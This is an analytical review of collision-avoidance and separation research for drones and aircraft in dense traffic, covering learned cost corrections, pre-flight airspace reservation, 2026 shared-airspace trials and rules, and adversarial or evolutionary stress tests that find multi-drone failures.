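In *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer studied drones with on-board avoidance but no planning layer. They cite a density limit for TCAS of 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile. This matches the official estimate of 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, since a circle of that radius covers 79 square nautical miles.

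The simulated airspace was a square 10 kilometres on each side. Drones took off at rates of 5 to 60 flights per square kilometre per hour, or 500 to 6,000 an hour in the whole square. Each flew from one random point to another, on average 5.2 kilometres away, so at an assumed speed of 20 metres per second an average direct flight takes 260 seconds. About 36 drones would be in the air at the lowest rate and about 430 at the highest, which is 4 to 50 times the TCAS limit of about nine aircraft for an area that size.

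The difference is smaller when measured in time. An aircraft at 450 knots covers five nautical miles in 40 seconds, while a drone at 20 metres per second covers 800 metres. At the highest take-off rate, about nine other drones would be within 800 metres of a drone, compared with 24 aircraft within five nautical miles in the TCAS estimate. But the simulated drones all flew at the same altitude, whereas the aircraft around an airliner fly at many different altitudes.

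### Learning a correction to the fused costs

Li and colleagues first built a system in the style of ACAS X that could only order turns. For each intruder, a table gives the total penalty for each of six advisories: no alert, hold the current heading, or turn left or right at 5 or 10 degrees per second. The total depends on the intruder's distance, bearing and relative heading and on both drones' speeds. It includes penalties for flying close to the intruder, for an NMAC, for turning sharply and for alerting at all.

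The system combines these costs by min-max fusion, which scores each advisory by its highest cost against any one intruder. Ong and Kochenderfer had applied the same approach to drones in *Short-term conflict resolution for unmanned aircraft traffic management* (2015) and, according to Li and colleagues, also found it safer than adding the costs.

As in ACAS X, each separate cost assumes that no other intruder exists. Li and colleagues therefore added a learned correction. Written as costs, their formula is

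C(s, a) = (1 − w) × F(s, a) + w × δ(s, a)

where s is the situation, a the advisory, F the fused cost, δ the correction and w the weight on the correction. A neural network calculates δ from the four closest intruders and the direction and distance of the destination. Another version of the network uses the closest intruder in each of four sectors around the drone.

The network learns by deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning:

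1. A simulated drone chooses an advisory, usually the one with the lowest corrected cost and sometimes a random one.
2. The simulator moves all the drones forward and charges for closeness, NMACs, turns and alerts. It also rewards progress towards the destination.
3. The program adds this immediate cost to the lowest corrected cost in the new situation, which gives a better estimate of what the advisory really cost.
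4. It adjusts the network so that the corrected cost moves towards this estimate. The fused cost F stays fixed.

After many repetitions, the correction can include effects that the pairwise tables leave out, such as a turn away from one drone that leads into the path of two more. But only one drone learned during training. The others used the uncorrected system with some randomness in their choices, so the network did not train in traffic where every drone used the corrected system.

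The corrected system alerted less often than the fused system and about as often as a system that considered only the closest intruder. In one four-drone example, the fused system commanded a gentle right turn where the corrected system gave no alert. When an intruder was closer, the corrected system could still command a sharp turn.

### What happened as traffic grew

An NMAC in this study meant that two drones came within 150 metres of each other, about ten times the horizontal limit in NASA's tests of ACAS sXu. These are the NMACs per 1,000 flight hours, with the correction based on the four closest intruders:

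| Take-offs per km² per hour | No system | Closest intruder only | Fused costs | Fused costs with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 16.6 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 30.2 | 8.4 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| 40 | 57.6 | 16.3 | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| 60 | 85.5 | 29.0 | 92.3 | 17.4 |

The fused system worked well up to 40 take-offs and then failed abruptly. At 60, drones that used it had 8 percent more NMACs per flight hour than drones with no system. That difference is about the size of the statistical error, so the safer conclusion is that the system gave no benefit.

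The correction clearly reduced NMACs at the lowest and highest rates. At the three rates in between, its advantage over the fused system was too small to distinguish from chance. Its effect on the length of the flights was much clearer. The next table gives the distance flown as a multiple of the direct distance:

| Take-offs per km² per hour | Closest intruder only | Fused costs | Fused costs with correction |
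|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| 20 | 1.14 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 40 | 1.25 | 3.09 | 1.44 |
| 60 | 1.30 | 7.69 | 1.62 |

Li and colleagues report distance rather than flight time, but the two are proportional at constant speed. At 60 take-offs, a flight with the fused system would therefore last nearly eight times as long as a direct one. The risk per delivery is the NMAC rate multiplied by the flight time. Compared with using no system, that risk would be about 8.3 times as high with the fused system and about a third as high with the correction.

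The absolute rates are hard to believe. In an hour, a drone flying at 20 metres per second has 22 square kilometres within 150 metres of its path. At the lowest take-off rate, that area would contain about eight other drones at any moment. Without avoidance, there should therefore be several NMACs per flight hour, but the published figure is 0.012. The published scale may be wrong, or the simulation may have counted NMACs in an unusual way. The comparisons between systems still hold if all their rates are off by the same factor.

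### How avoidance creates more encounters

Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the drones' winding paths. A drone that makes long detours meets more drones, so it has to turn again and stays in the air longer. Since new drones keep taking off at the same rate, the airspace fills up.

A simple model, which is not from the study, shows why the breakdown can be so sudden. Let λ be the take-off rate per square kilometre, T the flight time and T₀ the time for a direct flight. The number of drones in the air per square kilometre is then λT. The number of encounters per flight is proportional to this density and to the flight time, and so to λT². If every encounter adds the same delay, then

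T = T₀ + bλT²

where b is a constant that combines the delay and the frequency of encounters. This equation has no solution when λ exceeds 1/(4bT₀). Above that rate, drones enter the airspace faster than they can leave, and flight times keep growing for as long as the traffic continues. Choosing b to match the fused system's 21 percent detour at 20 take-offs puts the limit at about 34, and the real breakdown came somewhere between 20 and 40. The fit is rough, because the model predicts detours of only 4 and 9 percent at the two lowest rates, where the simulation had 11.

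The corrected system made the same detour at 20 take-offs but did not break down at 40 or 60. Its detours per encounter must have shrunk as traffic grew, which fits its lower alert rate.

Collision avoidance also changed how many drones were involved in each encounter. At 5 take-offs, more than half of encounters involved only two drones. At 40, the fused system shifted the mix towards encounters with more intruders. Li and colleagues measured this shift by comparing the distribution of intruder numbers with and without each system. At 60 take-offs, 41 percent of encounters under the fused system would need a different number of intruders to match the distribution without avoidance. The figure was 28 percent for the corrected system and 7 percent for the one that considered only the closest intruder.

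### Why a good risk ratio can mislead

Because a risk ratio is based on a fixed set of encounters, it cannot count those that happen only because an earlier manoeuvre changed a drone's route. In continuous traffic,

NMACs per flight hour = encounters per flight hour × probability of an NMAC per encounter

and a system can reduce the probability while increasing the number of encounters. The following numbers are invented:

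| | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters per flight hour | 2 | 6 |
| Probability of an NMAC per encounter | 10% | 4% |
| NMACs per flight hour | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Flight time | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |
| NMACs per flight | 0.10 | 0.18 |

A test on isolated encounters would give this system a risk ratio of 40 percent. Yet NMACs per flight hour rise by 20 percent, and collisions per flight hour rise equally if the share of NMACs that are collisions stays the same. The risk per flight rises by 80 percent because each flight also takes longer. In general, a system reduces the risk per flight only if its risk ratio, multiplied by the factors by which encounters per hour and flight time increase, is below 1.

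This hardly matters in today's airline traffic, because RAs are rare and a short climb seldom brings an aircraft near another one. Li and colleagues found that it can matter a great deal for drones, at least when the drones can only turn and have no planned routes. Letting them climb might have delayed the breakdown, since climbs sharply reduced conflicts in Romani de Oliveira and colleagues' tests of DAIDALUS.

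Li and colleagues also ran a stress test in which a fixed number of drones started 2 to 4 kilometres from a central point and flew towards it. The corrected systems had the fewest near mid-air collisions (NMACs). The system that considered only the closest intruder performed very badly with more than two drones, although it had been much safer than the fused system in continuous traffic at 60 take-offs. The ranking of two systems can therefore reverse between a single convergence and continuous traffic, so testers need to run both kinds of test.

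These convergences involved three or more drones, but the drones exchanged no coordination messages, so they could not have produced the deadlock that Lee and colleagues found in ACAS Xa.

### Reserving airspace before take-off

The planning layer is meant to prevent convergences altogether. *SkyTrakx* (Hsieh, Sibai and colleagues, 2020) presents software for simulating and checking such plans. Its basic unit is the operation volume, a list of regions of airspace and the times when a drone may be in each, so two drones may use the same region at different times.

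A central airspace manager keeps a list of all reservations. When a drone requests a volume of airspace, the manager compares it with every other drone's reservation and approves the request only if there is no overlap. A drone without approval waits and tries again. After reaching its destination, a drone gives back the airspace it no longer needs.

Hsieh and colleagues proved that this protocol keeps the drones apart. The manager approves only requests that don't overlap any other reservation, and the volume each drone follows always lies within its reservation, so no two drones are ever allowed in the same place at once. They verified the part about the manager automatically with a proof assistant, a program that checks logical arguments, but proved the rest by hand because the software could not represent continuous time.

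The proof holds for any number of drones. Unlike when coordinating vertical senses, checking each pair is enough here, because all the drones can fly at once if no two of their volumes overlap.

Hsieh and colleagues also proved that a drone can always get approval by delaying its flight enough, provided its route avoids other drones' final landing sites. The proof assumes that existing reservations are fixed, so it does not limit how long a drone might wait in continuous traffic, where new requests keep arriving.

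In simulations with 2 to 10 drones, the researchers compared large, long reservations with small, short ones. Ten drones took 95 seconds to pass through a narrow corridor with the large reservations and 42 seconds with the small ones. On a shared loop, the times were 486 and 169 seconds. The manager had to check more regions per second with the small reservations, 35 rather than 13 in the corridor and 91 rather than 18 on the loop.

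Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Simulation of Real-time Routing for UAS traffic Management*, also planned every flight before take-off. They divided the airspace into a grid, allowed only right-angle turns, and kept a drone on the ground if it had no free route. Compared with unmanaged traffic, planning removed all conflicts, reduced the number of flights by at most 3.3 percent and lengthened flights by less than 2.74 percent. These drawbacks appear small, but the drones had to fly at constant speed along the centres of their grid cells.

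Both results depend on drones following their plans. Hsieh and colleagues used simulated flights to calculate volumes that a drone is unlikely to leave, but a hardware failure can still force it out. They suggest that a system like TCAS could then take over, but SkyTrakx does not yet include one. A second drone that manoeuvres to avoid the first may leave its own volume and enter a third drone's. Neither the planning proof nor tests of on-board systems with only two drones cover that case.

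### Trials in shared airspace

US trials have mostly tested the planning layer. The FAA's *UFT Final Report* describes a field test, conducted with NASA and six UTM service companies, that demonstrated strategic coordination and secure data exchange. Wing, a drone delivery company, says it joined ANRA Technologies and Manna in June 2024 in the first operational US flights to share airspace through UTM. A month later, the FAA (2024) authorised Wing and Zipline to deliver packages in the same airspace near Dallas.

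The largest published result comes from the delivery companies Wing and Flytrex, which began sharing airspace around Dallas in May 2025. According to Flytrex figures in McNabb's *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (2026), the companies made about 8,000 flights in overlapping airspace at two locations in January and February 2026 and flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days. Flytrex reported no conflicts and said the system had separated every planned flight. By June, *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (sUAS News, 2026) reported nearly 10,000 overlapping flights a month with other operators.

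With no conflicts in 8,000 flights, the true conflict rate is probably below about one in 2,700, if the flights were independent and the operators would have noticed every conflict. But this result reflects success in separating flights at the planning stage, and the figures do not show how close the drones came in the air or whether three or more ever converged. Traffic was also light, averaging about 130 flights a day at each location, or 13 an hour over a ten-hour day. Even if each location covered only 10 square kilometres, that would be about a quarter of the lowest take-off rate Li and colleagues simulated.

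The on-board layer is much less mature. FAA officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that work to adapt airborne collision avoidance for drone flights beyond the operator's sight was at an early stage (*Transforming Aviation*, 2026). Crewed aircraft can broadcast their satellite-derived position by ADS-B Out, but the FAA generally bars small drones from doing so because large numbers of them could overload the frequencies. Drones therefore need another way to detect and coordinate with each other. The FAA has funded research on direct links between aircraft but told GAO that it had no long-term plan for them.

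### The rules in late 2026

The FAA's proposed Part 108, published in August 2025, would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. FLYING Magazine's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains that a companion rule, Part 146, would certify companies that plan flights to keep drones apart and monitor whether the drones follow those plans. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that the final rule was still under review, four days before its legal deadline. In October, Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reported that Wing and the helicopter maker Robinson disagreed on whether to separate traffic in advance or during flight.

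The proposal also changes who must give way. When the FAA reopened comments on this part in January 2026, it explained that drones would generally have right of way over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position, but would have to yield to those that do. Ryan lists further exceptions, including aircraft arriving at or leaving airports.

Like coordination messages, these right-of-way rules apply to two aircraft at a time and can form a cycle. Suppose a drone converges with two light aircraft, only one of which broadcasts its position. The drone must yield to the broadcasting aircraft, and the non-broadcasting aircraft must yield to the drone. Under the ordinary rule for converging aircraft, the broadcasting aircraft must yield to the non-broadcasting one if the latter is on its right. Each of the three must then yield to one aircraft and has right of way over the other. They might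 still pass safely by turning behind one another, but the rules do not specify which should move first.

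## How search finds failures among many drones

The tree search that Lee and colleagues used on ACAS X gets harder with each added aircraft, and they ran it with three at most. Two later studies searched for failures among more aircraft, one by varying starting positions instead of later manoeuvres, and the other by training hostile aircraft to disrupt a stream of traffic.

### Breeding difficult encounters

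*Testing Method for Multi-UAV Conflict Resolution Using Agent-Based Simulation and Multi-Objective Search* (Zou, Alexander and McDermid, 2016) looked for the simplest encounter that a conflict resolution algorithm cannot handle. Such an algorithm acts earlier than last-second avoidance and must also return each drone to its route. The simulated drones were small rotorcraft that could descend at 10 metres per second but climb at only 2. An incident meant two drones were less than 20 metres apart both horizontally and vertically.

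One drone, the own aircraft, always starts in the same place and flies level at 5 metres per second. Seven numbers describe each intruder. They are the time T until it should be closest to the own aircraft, the horizontal distance between the two at that moment, the direction of that distance, the vertical distance, and the intruder's ground speed, heading and vertical speed. The program works backwards from these numbers to a starting position:

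intruder's start = own aircraft's start + own aircraft's velocity × T + offset at closest approach − intruder's velocity × T

In one example, T is 20 seconds and the intruder should end up 5 metres to the side and 17 metres above. It flies at 7 metres per second on a heading of 131 degrees and descends at 2 metres per second. Under the formula, it starts about 192 metres ahead of the own aircraft, 101 metres to the side and 57 metres above.

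An encounter is a list of one to ten such intruders. The horizontal and vertical distances at closest approach never exceed 20 metres, so every intruder conflicts with the own aircraft from the beginning. The intruders need not conflict with each other.

Each encounter receives two scores:

- Closeness is 1 / (1 + p). At each moment, the program adds the metres by which the horizontal distance exceeds 20 to the metres by which the vertical distance exceeds 20, and p is the lowest total that any intruder reaches. Every incident scores 1.
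- Simplicity is 1 − (n − 2) / 9, where n is the number of drones. Two drones score 1 and eleven score 0.

The second score is a proxy for likelihood, based on the assumption that encounters with fewer drones happen more often. It leaves out everything else that affects how common an encounter is, such as its angles and speeds.

Zou and colleagues kept the scores separate because they saw no sensible way to weigh one against the other. One encounter beats another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. A four-drone incident scores 1 and 0.78, so it beats a ten-drone incident, which scores 1 and 0.11. It does not beat a two-drone encounter in which the drones miss each other by 25 metres horizontally and 22 metres vertically, which scores 0.125 and 1. The search returns the encounters that no other encounter beats, known as the Pareto front.

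To find them, Zou and colleagues used NSGA-II, a standard genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates by repeatedly selecting and varying the best ones:

1. The program creates 5,000 random encounters and simulates them all.
2. It ranks them and keeps the best 5,000 found so far. Between equally ranked encounters, it prefers those least like the others in their scores.
3. It picks parents from these and varies them by swapping intruders between two encounters, deleting an intruder, or changing an intruder's seven numbers slightly.
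4. It simulates the new encounters and repeats the process for 20 generations, or 100,000 encounters in total.

### Four drones that ORCA-3D could not keep apart

The algorithm under test was ORCA-3D, a widely cited open-source method in which every drone broadcasts its position and velocity. For each neighbour, a drone calculates the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent a conflict, and makes at least half of that change itself. Each of these calculations limits the velocities the drone can fly, and it picks one that satisfies the limits from all its neighbours.

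ORCA-3D considers several neighbours together, which the single-intruder tables of ACAS X cannot do. But it still splits the avoidance manoeuvre in half for each pair of drones separately, and assumes that the other drone can do its half. That may be untrue if a third drone is in the way or the manoeuvre requires a fast climb. With enough neighbours, a drone may have no permitted velocity left.

Zou and colleagues first tested ORCA-3D on 500,000 random encounters, in five batches, and found no incidents. As they point out, this makes the algorithm look capable of handling more than 11 drones. They then ran five evolutionary searches of 100,000 encounters each:

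| Search | Encounters on the Pareto front | Of these, incidents | Drones in the simplest incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 11 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | None found |
| 4 | 49 | 0 | None found |
| 5 | 13 | 8 | 10 |

All incidents score the same on closeness, so only those with the fewest drones can stay on the front. The 11 incidents from the second search must therefore all involve four drones. They may be slight variations on one failure, because the program breeds new encounters from its best ones.

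In the four-drone incident that Zou and colleagues plot, the own aircraft was flying level when one intruder climbed in above it and another approached from the left, also above. The own aircraft descended, and a third intruder climbing from below came too close. Descending was probably the natural choice, since a drone with these limits needs ten seconds to climb 20 metres but only two to descend that far. Zou and colleagues left the exact cause for further analysis. They had rewritten ORCA-3D in another programming language and added noise to the broadcast positions, either of which might have contributed.

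The evolutionary search and random testing are fairly matched in number of simulations, though the evolutionary runs took only about half as long because they favoured encounters with fewer drones. But five runs of each method are few. If the two methods were equally good, all three successful runs would come from the evolutionary search about one time in 12. The random result is also weaker evidence than it looks about any particular number of drones. If each number from 2 to 11 was equally common, about 50,000 of the random encounters had four drones, and finding no failures among them rules out only failure rates above roughly one in 17,000.

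Zou's *Supporting Validation of UAV Sense-and-Avoid Algorithms with Agent-Based Simulation and Evolutionary Search* also applied the approach to a prototype of ACAS Xu, where it again worked better than random search. A deterministic search method did slightly better in the easier cases and worse in the harder ones.

### Hostile aircraft in a stream of traffic

In *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (2023), Guo, Brittain and Wei argued that earlier stress tests examined only one system at a time, although dense traffic contains many, and looked for only one cause of failure at a time, although real failures can combine several. Lee and colleagues' three-aircraft search did test several systems together, since every aircraft carried ACAS X, but it varied only the pilots' behaviour, so the second criticism fits it better.

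The Multi-Agent Hybrid Adaptive Stress Testing (MAHAST) framework tested a neural network, developed earlier by Brittain and Wei, that keeps aircraft apart by issuing instructions to slow down, hold speed or speed up. The aircraft were simulated Airbus A320s, not drones. In each run, 30 of them flew along two fixed routes that crossed once. They could not leave their routes, but all could change speed every 12 seconds, between 156 and 346 knots.

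MAHAST has three kinds of search:

- The dynamic search takes control of one, two or five aircraft and trains them to cause conflicts by changing their speed. The rest use the tested system.
- The static search leaves every aircraft under the tested system and changes the minimum speed, or both the minimum and the maximum, before the run begins.
- The hybrid search does both. It chooses the minimum speed and the number of hostile aircraft before the run, and a trained network then controls those aircraft.

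The static search uses Bayesian optimisation. It estimates how many failures each speed setting would cause, then tries the setting where that estimate plus a bonus for uncertainty is highest.

A hostile aircraft receives a reward of 1 when it is within three nautical miles of any other aircraft, a partial reward between three and ten miles, and nothing beyond that. The reward has no term for likelihood, so although Guo and colleagues call the method adaptive stress testing, it looks for ways to cause failures regardless of how probable they are. The reward also suggests that a conflict here means a distance below three miles, which is 36 times the horizontal limit for a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

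The reward could also encourage the hostile aircraft to stay nearby without causing a conflict, because a conflict ends its flight. If a distance of four miles earned 0.8 points per decision, an aircraft that stayed there for a minute would collect 4 points over five decisions, more than the single point for an immediate conflict. Whether this happens depends on how the training discounts later rewards.

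### Trained adversaries compared with random ones

Guo and colleagues measured the average number of failed aircraft (those that had a conflict) per run over 200 runs. In their baseline, the hostile aircraft chose their speed changes at random. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures for conflicts between hostile and tested aircraft, assuming each conflict involves one of each.

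| Hostile aircraft | Failed aircraft, trained | Failed aircraft, random | Hostile aircraft that succeeded, trained | Hostile aircraft that succeeded, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 | 92% | 52% |
| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 | 88% | 47% |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 | 50% | 45% |

Training clearly helped with one or two hostile aircraft but made almost no difference with five, the setting closest to the dense, multi-aircraft traffic the framework was built for. Guo and colleagues describe the trained search as consistently better and do not discuss this drop in benefit.

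They also tested aircraft that had lost communication and held their speed. With ten of these and five hostile aircraft, the average rose to 13.12 failed aircraft, compared with 9.27 for random behaviour. With ten of these and one hostile aircraft, the averages were 8.09 and 7.28. Most of those failures were conflicts between a tested aircraft and one without communication, so the hostile aircraft added little.

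For the static and hybrid searches, Guo and colleagues report the worst average that each search found:

| What the search could change | Guided search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum speed | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Minimum and maximum speed | 5.40 | 2.60 |
| Minimum speed, number of hostile aircraft and their behaviour | 7.00 | 4.80 |

Changing two speed limits thus caused about as many failures as adding five hostile aircraft. This result may be a poor measure of the tested system's quality, because the search could narrow the allowed speeds to 280–300 knots. A system that can only adjust speed could then do very little to separate aircraft, since one would need nine minutes to gain three miles on another, compared with about one minute under the normal limits.

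Five trained hostile aircraft produced 5.30 failures, and the worst minimum speed produced 1.60. These add up to 6.90, almost the same as the hybrid result of 7.00, so the hybrid result does not show that the two causes together are worse than their sum. The comparison is rough because 5.30 is an average over 200 runs, while 1.60 and 7.00 are the highest values from a search. All six values in the table are multiples of 0.2, as they would be if each were an average of only five runs. The highest of many such noisy averages tends to overstate the true failure rate.

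### The three searches side by side

| | Lee and colleagues | Zou and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 3 | 2 to 11 | 30 per run |
| What the search may change | Every pilot's turns, climbs and speed changes | Number of intruders and how each one approaches | Speed changes of up to five hostile aircraft, and speed limits |
| How it scores likelihood | Probability density of the pilots' behaviour | Fewer drones count as likelier | It does not |
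| System tested | ACAS Xa prototype on all aircraft | ORCA-3D on all drones | Learned speed control on most aircraft |
| Failure | Within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically | Within 20 metres horizontally and vertically | Apparently within 3 nautical miles |
| Result | NMACs from 25 of 100 starting positions, grouped by cause | Incidents in 3 of 5 searches, the smallest with 4 drones | Average number of failed aircraft per run |

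The first two methods complement each other because a search over both starting positions and pilots' behaviour could find a common starting position from which only slightly unusual flying leads to a failure.

The MAHAST traffic is less dense than a reader might expect from the figure of 30, because aircraft entered four to six minutes apart. At 250 knots, an aircraft covers about 21 nautical miles in five minutes. If aircraft on each route were spaced this way, most conflicts among three or more aircraft would have to happen near the crossing.

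### Removing the bystanders

As with the three-aircraft failures of ACAS X, the two aircraft that came too close in these simulations might have done so alone. One replay is enough to check a single bystander, but several bystanders need a series of replays. Suppose aircraft A and B have a conflict while several others are nearby:

1. Replay the encounter with only A and B, both still using the avoidance system. If they come too close again, a two-aircraft test could have found the failure.
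2. If they pass safely, put the others back and leave out one at a time. If the failure disappears without C, then C was necessary.
3. If no single removal prevents the failure, remove two at a time, and so on. Either of two drones overhead might be enough to make A descend, so that removing just one of them changes nothing.
4. Replay A and B with no avoidance system. If they would have missed each other, avoiding a bystander created the conflict. If they would not, the bystanders kept the system from resolving a conflict that already existed.

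The remaining aircraft need the same sensor errors in every replay. Otherwise, testers have to repeat each replay many times and compare failure rates. Hostile aircraft should repeat their recorded actions, since a trained network controlling them might respond differently once an aircraft is missing.

Replaying a small encounter with every combination of bystanders takes little computing time. A ten-drone incident has eight bystanders, so there are 256 combinations of drones to keep or remove. Zou and colleagues simulated 100,000 random encounters in about 400 seconds, so 256 replays would take about a second. With 28 bystanders there are 268 million combinations, but removing the bystanders one at a time takes only 28 replays.

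Neither Zou and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues report this check. In the first study, there is good indirect evidence that the four-drone incident needed more than two drones. A two-drone incident would have scored perfectly on both measures and stopped the search, but none of the five searches found one. The random tests would also have included about 50,000 two-drone encounters, all without incident. The search does part of the check when it deletes an intruder, because a smaller encounter that still fails replaces the larger one. But it deletes intruders at random and may change the encounter in other ways at the same time, so it does not test every removal. There is no reason to think the ten-drone incidents needed all ten.

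The first study's search also could not find cases where the own aircraft avoids one drone and flies into another it would otherwise have missed, because every intruder was in conflict with it from the start. The simulator ignored incidents between two intruders. Zou and colleagues acknowledge these limits and advise anyone using the method in practice to include cases where avoiding one drone creates a conflict with another.

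In the MAHAST study, conflicts between two tested aircraft provide the closest thing to an answer, because no hostile aircraft was directly involved. These conflicts were more frequent with trained hostile aircraft than with random ones in 11 of the 15 settings. Guo and colleagues conclude that hostile aircraft can push tested aircraft into each other. That is plausible, but the effect was small. Even in the worst setting, these conflicts accounted for 0.47 failed aircraft per run, or about one conflict every four runs. Guo and colleagues also don't report how many conflicts occurred in the same traffic without hostile aircraft, so some might have happened anyway.

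### Swarm tests that use removal

Researchers who test drone swarms have made removal part of the search. Drones in a swarm work together on a task, so these tests do not represent independent delivery flights, but the drones must still avoid each other and any obstacles.

In *SWARMFLAWFINDER*, Jung, Ahad and colleagues send an outside drone towards a swarm to disturb it without hitting it. At each moment, the program recalculates where a swarm drone would go next with each nearby drone or obstacle removed in turn. If removing the outside drone would shift the path by 6 metres and removing each of two obstacles would shift it by 2 metres, the outside drone's causal contribution is 60 percent. The program then makes a small change to the test if the pattern of contributions is unfamiliar, and a large change if it is familiar.

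This search found 42 flaws in four swarm algorithms, spending 24 hours on each and using swarms of 4 to 15 drones. The algorithms' developers confirmed all 42. Not all of the flaws cause collisions, because the search also counted a mission as a failure if it took more than twice its usual time. Some resemble the failures of airliners and delivery drones. One algorithm made its drones react so strongly to outside objects that they hit each other. Another added up the separate pushes towards the goal, away from the outside drone and away from an obstacle, and the total pointed towards the obstacle. Jung and colleagues reproduced the resulting crash with real drones.

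Each fix for these flaws worked when Jung and colleagues applied it alone, but two fixes to the same algorithm conflicted when they applied all of them together. The team had to adjust the settings by hand to remove both flaws.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RSFuzz*, argue that removing objects takes too much computation to guide a search. In their example, a 15-drone mission has 1,400 time steps and 19 objects to remove, so each test needs 26,600 extra calculations. They instead score how close the whole swarm is to breaking rules on distance, speed, acceleration, spacing and progress, and aim the disturbance at the most influential drone. On three swarm algorithms, this was 17.75 percent more effective and 38.4 percent more efficient than the best earlier method. The extra computation matters much less for diagnosis, since a tester needs to remove bystanders only from the few tests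 that end in a collision.

A fault in one drone can also cause a collision between others. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) searched for cases in which a false position for one drone leads another to crash. The first drone is not part of the collision, so testing it alone would miss the failure. Such failures were easier to find in larger swarms. The first search tool succeeded in 48.8 percent of cases on one swarm algorithm and never on another. A revised tool succeeded in at least 60 percent of cases on both, which showed that the second algorithm had failures the first tool had missed.

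### Learned separation systems in 2026

Several studies from 2026 test neural networks that keep small drones apart, often by changing their speeds, as in the MAHAST study. They mostly vary the quality of the drones' position data. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) takes a network that has almost no NMACs when satellite navigation works properly and tests it when navigation is degraded.

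*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026) compares an ordinary network with one trained to withstand deliberately harmful position errors. The tests corrupt anywhere from none to all of the data, and the results are averages over 100 simulated episodes. One part of the training makes the network respond similarly to correct and corrupted data, and the other keeps it close to its original behaviour. The network performed poorly even with perfect data when trained with only the first part, and with only the second it did well until much of the data was corrupt. Only the combination worked across the range. The results are given as the number of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) and the smallest separation, so they don't show whether a drone misjudged its neighbour or a third drone had pushed it off course.

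Other work searches for failures in traffic management systems or among self-driving cars. *Revealing Safety-Critical Scenarios for UTM via Transformer* (2026) trains a program to disturb a central traffic management system with wind, obstacles and network delays, but does not test the drones' on-board systems. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds that most tests of self-driving cars still examine one car at a time. It describes three tools that simulate several self-driving cars together to find collisions that single-car tests miss.

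*Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) comes closest to addressing the question of bystanders. It simulates two drone fleets in seven combinations of control software and drone type, including learned, rule-based and random control. A few collisions remained, and the researchers suspect that they happen in very dense traffic, when one drone's manoeuvre confuses others or delays their reactions. Replaying those collisions without the drone that manoeuvred first would test this hypothesis.
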